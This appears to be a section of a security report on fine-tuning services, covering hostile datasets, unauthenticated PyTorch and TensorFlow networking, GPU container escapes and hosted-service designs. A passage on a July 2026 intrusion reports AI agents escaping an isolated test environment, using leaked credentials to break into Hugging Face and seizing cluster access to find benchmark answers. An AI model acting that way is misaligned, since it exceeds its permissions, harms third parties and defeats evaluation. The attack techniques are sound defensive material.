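Suppose the form asks for a learning rate. If the company reads it as a number, checks that it is in a sensible range and writes it into its own configuration, the retailer controls only that number. If the company instead accepts any setting name and passes it to Hydra as a command-line override, the retailer may be able to change the optimizer's target field. Adapters need similar care because they usually come with a settings file that names their base model. A loader that follows that reference could fetch a repository the retailer chose.

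The company can treat the publisher's `config.json` in the same way. A supported language model needs perhaps a dozen values, such as the vocabulary size and the number of layers, which the company can check and copy into a new file. Discarding every field it doesn't recognise would have stopped CVE-2026-4372 before anyone discovered it. This would not have stopped the Diffusers flaw that depended only on a file's presence, so the company should also delete any Python files from its copy of the repository.

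This works only for architectures that the company's libraries already support. When a customer wants a new model that depends on its publisher's code, either an engineer has to review that code and keep the reviewed version, or the company has to accept that the publisher can run programs inside the job.

As the NeMo importers show, the company controls the consent switch only if every library in between passes its choice on unchanged. It can test this after each upgrade by loading, with consent off, a harmless repository of its own whose Python file only writes a line to a log. If the line appears, some library has overridden the setting.

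## Can a dataset run code on the machine that loads it?

A dataset can run code if the software that loads it treats part of it as instructions. The retailer's photographs and captions are only data, but a dataset on a public hub may also include a script that prepares the examples, a settings file that tells the loader what to open, and containers that refer to other files. An uploader who can't run code through any of these may still make the loader read files on the machine, which can be nearly as damaging.

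### Loading scripts

Hugging Face's Datasets library used to let uploaders include a Python script to unpack their files, because researchers publish data in many layouts. JFrog's *From MLOps to MLOops* (2024) explains that the library's main loading function looked for a Python file with the same name as the repository and ran it by default. JFrog's example was a harmless version of MMLU, a set of exam questions for testing language models. An engineer could load it with two lines of Python that didn't mention a script.

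JFrog calls this an inherent vulnerability because it comes from the design rather than a programming mistake, so it gets no CVE and no patch. Its researchers studied six open-source platforms for managing machine-learning work and disclosed more than 20 CVEs, but they found no other library that ran a dataset's code this way. The platforms can make such a script more dangerous, because a pipeline may retrain a model automatically whenever its dataset changes, so the script could run without any engineer choosing to load the dataset.

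Hugging Face withdrew support for dataset scripts in stages. It disabled its website's preview for datasets with scripts because "some people were abusing it", according to a forum reply in *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*. Later versions of the library ran a script only if the user turned on `trust_remote_code`, a setting that Transformers also uses. Version 4.0.0, released in 2025, dropped support for scripts.

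The removal broke some popular datasets. In *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError*, NelsonGc reported that GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, no longer loaded, and its maintainer replied that they had no time to convert it. In another thread, *Cannot load Conll2003*, the advice was to use a converted copy or go back to version 3.6.0 or earlier. A company that goes back gets the old behaviour for every dataset its program loads, and many useful scripts will need consent to run. Engineers who often have to give consent will probably stop reading the scripts first.

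### Which formats hold only values?

Without a script, the uploader's influence depends on the file format and on the program that reads it.

| Format | What it can contain besides values | What a hostile file could make the loader do |
|---|---|---|
| CSV, JSON Lines | Nothing | Nothing, unless the program uses a value as a file name or a template |
| Parquet, Arrow | Column types and notes | Very little, with an up-to-date reader |
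| NumPy array file | Pickled Python objects | Run code, if the program allows pickles |
| HDF5 | References to data in other files | Read files on the machine |
| Tar archive | Links, and files of any format | Write outside the intended folder, if the program doesn't check names and links |
| fsspec reference file | Locations of pieces of other files, and templates | Read other files, or run code through a template |

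CSV and JSON Lines are plain text. Parquet and Arrow store typed columns in binary form, and Hugging Face recommends Parquet to people who have to replace a script. Parquet's specification has a field for keeping a column in a separate file, but ordinary datasets leave it empty. The software that reads a file can still add a risk that the format doesn't have. Before version 14.0.1, PyArrow, the usual Python library for both formats, used pickle to rebuild certain custom column types, so a malicious Parquet file could run code (CVE-2023-47248).

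HDF5 is a scientific data format that organizes arrays within one file, like files in folders on a disk. A feature called external raw storage allows an array's numbers to be kept in another file. The HDF5 file records that file's path, and the library reads the numbers from there. This lets a laboratory describe a huge recording in HDF5 without copying it.

Even a format that holds only values can give access to other files if the program uses a value as a path. Suppose the retailer sends a folder of photographs and a table listing each photograph's file name and caption. Versions of the Datasets library up to 5.0.0 joined each name to the folder's location without checking it properly, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-66007* (2026). A name could therefore point outside the folder to any file the program could read. As MITRE's *CVE-2026-66007* (2026) explains, the library then put that file's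 contents into the dataset when it saved or uploaded a copy. If the company let the retailer download the processed dataset, the retailer would receive the company's file.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well models find and exploit software flaws. They had escaped OpenAI's isolated environment and inferred that Hugging Face might host the test's solutions. On 10 July one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and confirmed that the credentials allowed uploads, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

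Hugging Face runs a service that opens uploaded datasets to show their first rows on its website. According to Elastic, which sells security-monitoring software, the agents first tried to make this service fetch credentials from an internal cloud address, but the Datasets library blocked the request because the address was not on its list of permitted web addresses. On 11 July an agent uploaded an HDF5 file that used external raw storage to refer to files on the processing machine. The list did not cover local paths, so the service read those files and returned their contents as dataset rows.

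One of those files held the worker's environment variables (the settings a program receives when it starts), including credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. The agent got them by uploading a valid file and reading the preview, without running any commands.

An agent then used a different HDF5 technique to make a worker return a small piece of neighbouring memory, a step most press accounts leave out.

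The agents got code to run through fsspec, a Python library that gives programs a common interface to many kinds of storage. An fsspec reference file combines pieces of other files into one and can use templates to shorten repeated addresses. The service evaluated these templates in Jinja without its restricted mode, so a template could run commands. One agent confirmed that this would work but did not do it. Soon afterwards, an agent used it to run a command on a production worker. *The Hugging Face Breach Was Not a Prompt Injection Problem* (Callahan, 2026) reports that the template was in a field meant for a number. If so, accepting only digits there would have blocked it.

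Accounts of the incident differ, partly because Hugging Face published two that disagree. Its disclosure of 16 July described the HDF5 route as a "remote-code dataset loader" and counted both routes as ways to run code. Its fuller timeline of 27 July, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length, describes the HDF5 route as reading files and only the template as running code. OpenAI's report agrees with the later version. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* places the local paths in the dataset's settings, whereas OpenAI describes them as part of the HDF5 file.

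### What the workers could reach

The agents ran code on 41 dataset workers. Each compromised worker checked a public Hugging Face dataset every five seconds for further instructions and uploaded its results there. A dataset worker has to contact the hub to do its job, so a rule that allowed traffic only to Hugging Face would not have blocked this channel.

The agents used one worker to gain full control of the machine it ran on. They also used the worker's credentials to read a secret belonging to a tool that connects Hugging Face's clusters, which gave them administrator-level access. noze attributes that access to a setup mistake that put the tool's shared account in the administrators' group. The agents went from running code on one worker to administrator access on several clusters in under 13 hours.

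They then collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud storage, code repositories and staff messaging system, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also changed a private repository and proposed merging the change, but the proposal was closed and the change did not reach any product. According to Hugging Face, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, which appear to contain tasks and solutions from ExploitGym and a similar benchmark. An agent encrypted a 16-megabyte private archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset.

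The agents were looking for test answers, but another intruder could have used the same access to take much more or to try to alter popular models. Hugging Face checked its published packages and container images and found no tampering.

Hugging Face closed both routes, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It also tightened the rules on which containers may start in its clusters, and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes, any day of the week. Callahan and noze add that it blocked workers from the cloud service that hands out machine credentials, which they could previously reach. According to Callahan, the tool that connected the clusters now has separate credentials for each cluster.

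Most of these changes limit what an intruder can do after taking over a worker. Hugging Face listed four weaknesses, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Only "unsafe dataset processing" concerns the dataset itself. The others are exposed cloud metadata, overly broad access and long-lived credentials.

### Was it a flaw in HDF5?

The HDF Group, which maintains the HDF5 format, says no. It points out in *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident* that external raw storage is intended, documented behaviour dating from version 1.0.0, and that the library has only the permissions of the program that uses it. Heber (2026), the group's executive director, describes the feature as useful in controlled environments. TensorFlow's maintainers make a similar defence of operations that write files.

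The HDF Group is right that its library can't determine which local files a service wants to keep private. But while users can learn to treat a model as a program, that argument is harder to apply to a table of measurements. Few people expect a data file to fetch another one, and JFrog's comment on inherent vulnerabilities, that "either you know about them or you don't", fits this case. A file reader that blocked external storage unless the program requested it would slightly inconvenience some laboratories, but it would have stopped the first leak. The HDF Group has asked users for their views on safeguards.

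The Datasets library stopped running uploaders' scripts in version 4.0.0. Hugging Face's *Releases* shows that a later release added support for HDF5, a container format that can point at local files. Each new format that a loader supports brings its lesser-known features with it, though the people who add the format mostly want it for its arrays.

Vulnerability records are a poor guide to this kind of risk. The HDF Group's *Release of HDF5 2.2.0 and Two August Events (Newsletter #210)* describes fixes for several flaws that have CVEs, including a memory overflow that a malicious file could trigger. The release also includes an earlier fix for a crash in h5repack, a tool that rewrites HDF5 files, which a company might well use to clean up uploads. But the agents' first file was valid, so a fix for malformed files would not have stopped it.

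The record for NVIDIA's NeMo flaw CVE-2025-33245, by contrast, sounds more relevant to datasets than it may be. NVIDIA warns that "malicious data could cause remote code execution", according to Mondoo, a vulnerability-management company. The published description doesn't specify whether "data" means training examples or a saved object such as a checkpoint. Mondoo's entry mentions serialization, the saving and rebuilding of objects, which suggests something like a pickle file rather than a retailer's captions. The severity score of 8.0 is for an attack that requires a low-privilege account and some action by a user, perhaps opening the file. A data-only service that uses NeMo should install the fix anyway, since it can't rule out that a customer's upload reaches the flawed code.

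### The first machine to open an upload

Hugging Face's workers opened datasets to show people what was inside, not to train on them. A fine-tuning service does similar work before a job starts, when it checks that the retailer's file has the right columns, counts the tokens to estimate the price, displays a few examples for confirmation, and converts everything to the format the trainer expects. A separate worker often does all this on an ordinary server without a GPU. In that case, the training machine is the second or third to read the file, and securing only the training job leaves the earlier machines unprotected.

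The early workers can also be more valuable targets than the training job. A training job needs one customer's examples and one base model, while a validation worker may handle uploads from every customer, so it tends to hold credentials for the shared storage and the job-tracking database. It also returns output to the uploader, so an attacker could make use of a memory leak like the one in torchvision's GIF decoder.

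Showing the preview from the converted copy wouldn't help, because the converter would already have copied the leaked file into it. The worker that first reads an upload therefore needs the same isolation as an image converter and shouldn't hold long-lived credentials.

The fine-tuning company can also limit what the loader interprets. It can accept only CSV, JSON Lines and Parquet, plus photographs in the formats it expects, and ask customers with HDF5 files to convert them before uploading. It can choose the loader and its settings and ignore any settings file in the upload. For photographs listed in a table, it can work out each full path, following any links, and reject any that lead outside the customer's folder.

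The version of the loading library matters on each of these machines. If a company updates the software on its GPU servers but leaves an old copy of Datasets on the server that counts tokens, the file-name flaw remains on the machine that receives the retailer's table first.

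## What can other users of a training cluster reach?

Other users of a cluster can often connect to a training job's machines unless the operator isolates the job. With some PyTorch and TensorFlow features, connecting is enough to run code on those machines. The developers of both frameworks deliberately left out access checks and expect operators to keep untrusted users off the network.

### How training machines find each other

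When the fine-tuning company trains the retailer's model on several GPUs, it normally starts one process per GPU. Each process receives its own number, the total number of processes, and the address and port of the process that coordinates startup. The coordinator runs TCPStore, a small PyTorch key-value store. The other processes connect to it, record how they can be reached, and look up the others. The port is easy to guess, because vLLM's *Security Guide* gives 29500 as a default and the security company Snyk uses the same number in an example PyTorch job.

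The processes then connect to each other directly and average their gradients after every step. Suppose four GPUs compute gradients of 0.2, 0.4, −0.1 and 0.3 for one weight. The average is 0.2, and all four apply it. If someone on the network changes the last number to 4.3, the average becomes 1.2, and all four copies of the model move six times as far as they should. The copies still match, so a check that compares them would find nothing wrong.

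Distributed programs often send each other settings and status messages as pickles, which can run code, unlike gradients, which are only numbers. PyTorch also offers remote procedure calls (RPC), which let one machine run a function on another. Ordinary gradient averaging does not need RPC, though some more complicated training programs use it.

PyTorch's security policy states that the distributed features have no authorization, send messages unencrypted, and "accept connections from anywhere, and execute the workload sent". Anyone with access to the network can therefore run code with the permissions of the user who started the job. TensorFlow gives nearly the same warning about its server for distributed computing, which "executes the graphs it is sent without performing any checks". Both projects intend these features for internal networks only.

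Both also justify the design by performance, which is a better reason to omit encryption than to omit authorization. A model with 8 billion weights produces 16 GB of gradients per copy of the model at every step, at two bytes per number, and encrypting all of that could slow training. Checking a shared secret would happen only once, when a process connects. Performance is also a weaker reason to omit encryption for a company that mostly trains adapters. A rank-16 adapter covering 100 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has about 13 million numbers, or 26 MB of gradients, roughly 600 times less.

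### When is a peer an attacker?

The internal network is safe only if everyone on it is trustworthy, and several kinds of outsider can get onto it. Another tenant is an obvious example, because in a service that accepts customers' code, every customer starts with a program running inside the cluster.

A colleague's notebook is easier to overlook. Engineers often work in notebooks on the same network as the training jobs, with access to the same storage. Even if the colleague is honest, a compromised package in the notebook gives an attacker the same access, as the hijacked release of PyTorch Lightning could have done.

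A customer of a service that accepts only data can become a peer by submitting a malicious file that takes over a worker. The intruders at Hugging Face started on a dataset worker and reached several clusters. A firewall between jobs would not protect the other machines in the same job, because those machines have to accept the compromised worker's messages.

An attacker can tamper with a job through shared storage without a network connection to it. Someone who can write to the folder where the job keeps its checkpoints can replace one and wait for the job to load it when it resumes.

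| Peer | What it can reach if nothing separates it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Another tenant on the same network | The job's coordinator, its messages and any RPC service | A separate network for each tenant |
| Another tenant on the same GPU host | All of the above, and the whole host if the tenant escapes its container | A virtual machine, or a host of its own |
| A colleague's notebook | The job's ports, and often its datasets and checkpoints | A separate network for notebooks, and read-only storage access |
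| A compromised worker in the same job | Every other worker, the gradients and the finished model | Isolating file decoding from training, and credentials that work only for that job |
| A compromised ingestion worker | Any port and storage its network and credentials allow | Short-lived credentials, and no route to the training network |
| Anyone who can write to shared storage | Checkpoints, datasets and scripts that a job will load later | Separate write permissions, and hashes kept somewhere else |

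### One behaviour, rated from 2.6 to 10

PyTorch's RPC feature has received at least three CVE numbers for behavior that its developers roughly intended. According to SecurityWeek, a worker packs a function and its data into an object and sends it to the master, the machine that coordinates the job. The master unpacks the object and runs the function. Nothing restricts the worker to functions that the program's author wrote, so it can also choose Python's built-in functions, including those that run arbitrary code.

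The first number, CVE-2024-5480, appeared in June 2024. According to heise's *Vulnerability in PyTorch allows command injection via RPC on the master node*, the German government's computer-security team rated the flaw 10 out of 10. The change history in NVD's *CVE-2024-5480* shows that huntr, the AI bug-bounty platform that had registered the CVE, withdrew it in October 2024. Another entry, CVE-2024-48063, appeared later that month and is still listed, with a note in OSV's *PYSEC-2024-259* (2024) that several parties dispute it "because this is intended behavior".

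huntr then published CVE-2024-7804 on 20 March 2025, with a score of 9.8. That score assumes an attacker who can connect over a network, without an account or any help from a user. Twelve days later huntr withdrew this one too, and the score dropped to 2.6, according to the history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-7804* (2025). The new score assumes that the attacker needs an account, a user's help and favourable conditions, and can only slightly alter data. GitLab's *CVE-2024-7804* (2025) gives the reason for the withdrawal as "known functionality of PyTorch", and Red Hat's *CVE-2024-7804* gives the same one.

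PyTorch's code did not change in those twelve days. The two scores rest on different assumptions about who can connect. If only the company's own machines can reach the master, an attacker who connects to it has already broken in, and RPC adds little. On a cluster where strangers share a network, 9.8 is close to right, because a peer needs neither an account on the job nor anyone's help. The 2.6 score fits neither situation well, since a peer who can run any function on the master can do far more than slightly alter data.

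Withdrawing the CVE was defensible, because a CVE normally prompts people to install a fix and there was none. In the PyTorch forum thread *1 High-Security vulnerability found in Black Duck scan*, a user upgraded from version 2.2.2 to 2.4.1 to clear a scanner's warning about RPC, but the warning remained. A reply pointed out that the risk applies only to people who use the distributed features, which belong in trusted environments. The remaining disputed entry could falsely reassure people who upgrade, because OSV lists version 2.5.0 as fixed. The security policy for 2.6.0 still contains the warning about unchecked connections, so upgrading does not make it safe to expose an RPC port.

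But because it was withdrawn, a company that relies on CVE feeds gets no alert about one of the easiest ways to take over a training job, and has to learn about it from the policy.

### When following the advice isn't enough

A service can be exposed to the public even when its operator tries to keep it on a private network. GitLab's *CVE-2025-47277* (2025) describes such a flaw in vLLM, a program for running language models that uses TCPStore to connect machines sharing work. The operator supplied a private network address, expecting the service to listen only there, but TCPStore used that address only for outgoing connections and listened on every network the machine belonged to. If one of those networks was public, an attacker could reach the service and send it a malicious pickle.

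vLLM's developers reported this to PyTorch, whose maintainers replied that the behaviour was intentional. vLLM 0.8.5 added a workaround that forces the service to listen on the chosen address.

This flaw's scores reflect the same disagreement about networks. The CVE record rates it 9.8, assuming an attacker can connect from anywhere. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-47277* rates it 7.5, assuming an attacker on a neighbouring network who needs favourable conditions. Red Hat reasons that the interface belongs inside a secured cluster and that only an unusual vLLM configuration uses the vulnerable code. Its argument is weaker because the flaw defeated the setting that operators used to keep the interface inside the cluster.

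vLLM's developers now repeat PyTorch's warning to their own users and recommend a dedicated network, firewalls that open only the necessary ports, and an explicit address for each machine. The firewall matters most, because it works whichever address the software decides to listen on.

### What the frameworks leave to operators

TensorFlow's maintainers list four concerns when several tenants share an installation: tenant isolation, resource allocation, model sharing and hardware attacks. They make the operator responsible for isolation, so they do not treat a lack of it as a vulnerability in TensorFlow.

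The maintainers give the example of ModelServer, a program that collects the graphs from several saved models and runs them in parallel. They want operators to separate the tenants' data and networks. Otherwise one tenant could send a graph that executes under another's identity, and the activity would be logged under the wrong tenant's name.

PyTorch's 2.6.0 policy has no comparable section for the framework itself. The documentation for TorchServe, PyTorch's program for serving models, lists the same four concerns and also makes users responsible for keeping parallel models away from each other's data. TorchServe requires an access token by default, unlike PyTorch's distributed features, probably because a serving program has to accept requests from outside.

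With both frameworks, the separation therefore has to come from the operating system, the network and the GPU software.

### What separates two tenants on a GPU host?

Many services put each customer's job in a container, which gives a program its own view of the files and processes on a machine. All the containers on a machine share one operating-system kernel, the core program that controls the hardware. The software that connects containers to Nvidia GPUs is usually the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, parts of which run with full privileges on the host machine.

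Researchers have found serious flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit every year since 2024. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a 2025 flaw (CVE-2025-23266, rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity) in the setup steps that the toolkit runs on the host when a container starts. A customer who supplied a malicious container image could take full control of the host and read or alter the data and models of every other customer on it. Wiz had reported a similar flaw in 2024. SecurityWeek noted that the 2024 flaw could affect services such as Hugging Face and SAP AI Core, which run customers' training jobs in containers on shared GPUs.

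In May 2026, an IBM researcher broke the toolkit again with a single bug at the hacking contest Pwn2Own (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*). A second team tried but ran out of time. In July, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) listed a race condition in the toolkit, with a severity rating of 8.5, that might allow code execution. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* gives 1.19.1 as the fixed version.

The 2025 flaw mattered most to services that accept users' code, because the attack was in the container image. A retailer who took over an image-decoding worker would be inside a container the company had built, so they could not have used the flaw without also getting a malicious container image to run. Wiz also warns that a host's exposure to the internet doesn't affect the danger, so a company that patches its public servers first would start with the wrong machines.

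Wiz concludes that containers are not a strong barrier and that services with several tenants need at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualization. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor keeps it apart from the others on the same host. GPUs make virtualization harder. In KubeFM's interview *GPU Containers as a Service* (2026), the engineer Landon Clipp describes a platform he built that runs each container inside its own small virtual machine. Nvidia's standard tools for managing clusters expect the GPU driver to be on the host, which it isn't in this setup, so Clipp had to replace part of them. Machines with eight GPUs took more than 30 minutes to start until Clipp's team cut that to a few minutes.

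Clipp also had to partition NVLink and the ordinary network separately. NVLink connects the GPUs inside a server directly, so its traffic bypasses an ordinary firewall. A trusted virtual machine controls which GPUs can exchange data over NVLink. For the ordinary network, Clipp used rules based on each workload's identity instead of its address, because addresses in a cluster change constantly. These rules would keep another tenant away from the retailer's TCPStore.

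Google's gVisor is a lighter alternative that puts a layer of software between a container and the host's kernel, but Clipp found it unsuitable for GPUs. Nvidia changes its driver interface so often that Google has to update gVisor for every driver release, and gVisor supports only a few GPU models.

Virtual machine isolation can fail too. A team at the same Pwn2Own contest won $200,000 for an attack on VMware's ESX hypervisor, according to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Earn $1.3 Million at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026). The toolkit attack earned $50,000. The gap is some evidence that hypervisors are harder to break, though prizes also partly reflect how much the organisers want a particular target.

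A breach in South Korea may prove more informative than the contests. NHN Cloud, which runs the country's National AI Data Center in Gwangju, disclosed on 6 December 2026 that an attacker got in through a flaw in an Nvidia GPU driver. According to KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach*, the attacker reached a container, malicious code later turned up on some hypervisors, and some customers' virtual servers contacted outside addresses. NHN Cloud has not named the driver, its version or a CVE, so other operators cannot yet check whether they have the same flaw. The public account doesn't explain how the attacker got from the container to the hypervisors, the step that matters most for tenant separation.

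Renting out whole servers avoids most of these problems, but it is expensive for small jobs. Training a retailer's adapter might need only one of a server's eight GPUs, leaving the other seven idle.

### What the previous tenant leaves behind

A job may be able to read the weights or training examples of the job that ran before it if the GPU memory isn't cleared in between. TensorFlow's maintainers also warn that, as side-channel research suggests, one program may be able to infer another's data from how their shared GPU behaves, and that GPU bugs might let an attacker leave malicious code running for the next user.

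Disks have the same weakness. Cloudflare (2026) disclosed in September that its Containers service could expose data left on disk by earlier customers' workloads, a flaw found by outside researchers at Accomplish. Training jobs often copy their examples and the base model to the server's local disk, because reading them over the network would leave the GPUs idle. On a host with this flaw, the next customer could find the retailer's photographs. The operator therefore has to wipe the disk as well as the GPU memory between tenants, including after a job crashes, when the program's own clean-up may not run.

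## What do hosted fine-tuning services let customers control?

Depending on the service, hosted fine-tuning customers control anything from a file of examples to the entire training program. Customers who can already run code have little use for a flaw in an operator kernel, but those who can send only examples have to find a flaw in the software that reads them.

In the table, "between" means that customers influence training with their own code or tensors, but their code stays out of the training process.

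| Service | What the customer supplies | Where the customer's code runs | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, supervised and preference fine-tuning | Example file, choice of model, a few numeric settings | Nowhere | Data-only |
| OpenAI, reinforcement fine-tuning | Example file, choice of model, and a grader that can be a Python function | A restricted environment at OpenAI | Between |
| Microsoft Azure, OpenAI models | Training and validation files, choice of model, sometimes a grader | Nowhere, with the built-in graders | Data-only |
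| Google Vertex AI, Gemini tuning | Examples for one of Google's models | Nowhere | Data-only |
| Google Vertex AI, custom jobs | A container, or commands to run in one | Google's servers | Code-accepting |
| Amazon Bedrock | Example file, choice of model, address of a grading function | The customer's own Amazon account | Between |
| Amazon SageMaker | A container | Amazon's servers | Code-accepting |
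| SAP AI Core | A workflow file that starts containers | SAP's cluster | Code-accepting |
| Thinking Machines' Tinker | Token numbers and other tensors, adapter rank, choice of loss | The customer's own computer | Between |
| Fireworks AI, training interface | Much the same as Tinker | The customer's own computer | Between |

The simplest services take a file, a model name and a few numbers. Microsoft's *Create a fine-tuning job* requires the name of a supported model and an uploaded JSON Lines file, and OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job* describes nearly the same request. For training on pairs of better and worse answers, OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* lists four settings, none of which is an operator attribute such as stride. They are batch size, number of passes over the data, a learning-rate multiplier, and beta, which penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour.

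In *Attacking Cloud Service Providers*, senyuuri groups SageMaker's bring-your-own-container option with other formats that the platform runs as programs.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. According to its deprecation schedule, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and remaining customers can create new jobs only before 6 January 2027. According to the software company Tessl (2026), Google still offers managed tuning of Gemini, and Amazon offers it for Anthropic's Claude. Some of OpenAI's customers will probably move to services that train open-weight models, which often give them more control than uploading a file does.

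### Graders that customers write

Reinforcement fine-tuning trains a model on scores instead of example answers. As OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains, the service samples several answers to each prompt, runs the customer's grader to score them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A retailer's grader might award a point when a product description mentions the right colour.

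Most of the grader types in OpenAI's *Graders* resemble fill-in forms more than programs. A customer can compare two texts, measure their similarity with a standard formula, or have another model give a score. Placeholders can insert only text from the training example or the model's answer. They are much more limited than the Jinja templates that let intruders run commands at Hugging Face in July 2026. To combine several scores, the customer writes a formula from five arithmetic operators and eight functions, such as `min` and `sqrt`.

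OpenAI also accepts a Python grader, which can contain any code up to 256 kB. It runs without network access and is limited to two minutes, 2 GB of memory and 1 GB of disk space. The grader receives the model's answer and the matching row of the training file, and must return a number. If it crashes or returns anything else, the answer scores 0.

So a hostile grader can pass only a score to the training job, unless it escapes its environment. *Graders* lists the limits but doesn't describe the technology that enforces them, so an outsider can't judge how hard an escape would be.

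Amazon keeps the customer's grading code out of its training service. AWS's *LambdaGraderConfig* has a single field, the address of a function on Lambda, Amazon's service for running small programs on demand. The customer writes the evaluation logic, according to AWS's *Setting up reward functions for open-weight models*. Bedrock sends the function the model's answers and gets scores back, so a malicious function attacks only the customer's own account. Bedrock still has to check the scores, because a single NaN could spoil the model if the trainer doesn't catch it.

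An earlier version of Microsoft's guide listed string checks, text similarity and model-based graders, none of which runs the customer's code. Azure pauses a reinforcement fine-tuning job when its cost reaches $5,000, according to a newer version of the guide. The customer can then resume the job with no further limit.

A grader can also run code that neither the customer nor the service wrote. When a customer trains a model to write programs, the obvious way to score them is to run them. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, warns that such code can change the host's files or use the network, and offers sandboxes for it. OpenAI's Python environment blocks network access, but a company that writes its own grading system has to block it itself.

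### Importing a customer's model

Some services accept models that customers trained elsewhere. The customer uploads a folder, the service records it in a registry, and a server later loads it to answer requests or continue training. This may amount to accepting code, depending on what the files can refer to.

Unit 42's *ModeLeak* reports that importing a model into Vertex AI was riskier than it looked, because a file beside the weights named the container image for running the model. The researchers exported an ordinary model from Vertex AI, replaced the image name in that file with the name of their own image, then imported the folder and deployed the model. This gave them a shell on a server in Google's part of the system.

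Wiz researchers needed only a weights file to run their own code on Hugging Face's inference service. They copied GPT-2, an old OpenAI language model, added code to the pickle file and uploaded the result to Hugging Face as a private model. Hugging Face scanned pickle files and highlighted dangerous ones, but its inference service ran them because many users still depended on the format. The code ran when the researchers queried the model.

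A service that accepts only safetensors weights for architectures it already supports stays close to data-only.

### Services that expose single training steps

Tinker is the first product of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, according to *Fine-Tuning Simplified*. Customers write their own training loop in Python and run it on an ordinary computer. The loop calls the service for each computationally heavy step, such as computing gradients, updating weights or sampling text. Tinker trains LoRA adapters for open-weight models, the largest of which has more than a trillion parameters, and supports vision-language models.

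The customer's tokenizer and dataset also stay on the customer's machine, according to the documentation for retrain, a training tool that can use Tinker. The service therefore doesn't have to parse CSV or HDF5 files. But it receives token IDs directly, without a tokenizer of its own to limit their values.

Customers can even define their own loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, without sending the function to the service. Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* describes five steps:

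1. The customer's program prepares the examples.
2. The server runs the model and returns the logarithm of the probability it gave each target token.
3. The customer's program calculates the loss from these numbers.
4. It then calculates how much the loss would change with each of them.
5. The server multiplies each log-probability by the matching rate of change, adds up the results, and computes the weight gradients from that sum.

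Suppose the loss is the sum of the squared log-probabilities, and two tokens have log-probabilities of −1 and −2. The loss is 1 + 4 = 5, and its rates of change are −2 and −4. The server calculates (−1 × −2) + (−2 × −4) = 10. This total differs from the loss but changes at the same rates, so the weight gradients are exact. The method takes 1.5 times as much computation as a built-in loss and up to three times as long.

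The added security risk is also modest. The server receives numbers instead of a pickled Python function, and it runs only operations that Thinking Machines chose. Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* listed three built-in choices, one for ordinary training and two for reinforcement learning. The customer still sets values and shapes more directly than someone who uploads a text file.

Fireworks AI offers similar calls, but its Fireworks AI guide describes dedicated trainers, whereas Tinker's customers share machines.

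### What customers' code has reached

In 2024 Wiz tested services that run customers' models or training code, and none of the attacks it described needed a flaw in a PyTorch or TensorFlow kernel.

SAP AI Core exists to run customers' training jobs, so running code on it required no flaw. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes how researchers then got around the proxy that restricted their container's network access. SAP stopped customers from running as the administrator but let them pick any other user ID, including the proxy's own, whose traffic was exempt from the restrictions. The researchers then found six storage volumes that held customers' code and training data and required no password. They also found a software-installation server that accepted commands from anyone on the internal network, and used it to install a container with full control of the cluster. This exposed customers' credentials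 for outside services such as Amazon's cloud.

Wiz reported this in January 2024, and SAP issued its first fix on 16 February. Twelve days later, the researchers bypassed it using two new vulnerabilities. SAP completed its fixes in May, and Wiz says no customer data was compromised.

Replicate runs customers' models in containers and held requests from many customers in a shared queue. *The risk in malicious AI models* describes how Wiz researchers reached that queue through a container that shared a network with theirs and had an open, unencrypted connection to it. They inserted their own commands into the connection, which had already passed the password check, and showed that they could read and change the output of another account, which they also owned. In *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, nickstenning reports for Replicate that it encrypted its internal traffic and removed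 the containers' network privileges within 24 hours.

The researchers used the altered GPT-2 on Hugging Face to reach the cloud service that gives each machine its credentials. This let them act as the machine and read secrets stored in the cluster. Separately, they ran code while their application was being built on the company's service for hosting small applications, and gained write access to a registry of other customers' container images. Wiz advised blocking containers from the credential service and requiring a login for the registry. Hugging Face worked with Wiz on the fixes, but the July 2026 intruders also used exposed cloud credentials, this time from dataset workers.

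Unit 42's custom-job attack on Vertex AI stayed within one customer's project. A custom job runs under a Google-managed account, which could read and write all of the project's storage and read all its tables in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, so someone allowed only to create training jobs could reach all of this data. If the fine-tuning company had run every retailer's job in one project, a malicious script in one job could have read the files of all the others, which Google would have treated as belonging to a single customer.

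The model that Unit 42 deployed with its own container image could copy every other model in the project, including adapters for language models that Google's console doesn't let users export. Google had fixed both problems by the time The Hacker News (2024) reported them that November.

A flaw in NVIDIA's container toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, allows a better comparison of operators. The toolkit checked a set of file paths before attaching them to the container, but attaching one could change where the next one led. An attacker who supplied the container image could use this to reach the host's files. Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025) describe exploiting the flaw at Replicate and DigitalOcean in *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*. They found the password for the central queue of customers' requests on the Replicate host, and credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines on the DigitalOcean host,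 along with customers' models, source code and secrets.

Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025) also tried it on Azure. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* reports one minor impact, one intrusion that alerted the defenders, and one complete takeover. The takeover was evidently of DigitalOcean. According to a machine-written summary of the work, the impact on Azure was at the mild end, with no access to other tenants. The same flaw, exploited by the same people, had very different consequences because the hosts held different credentials.

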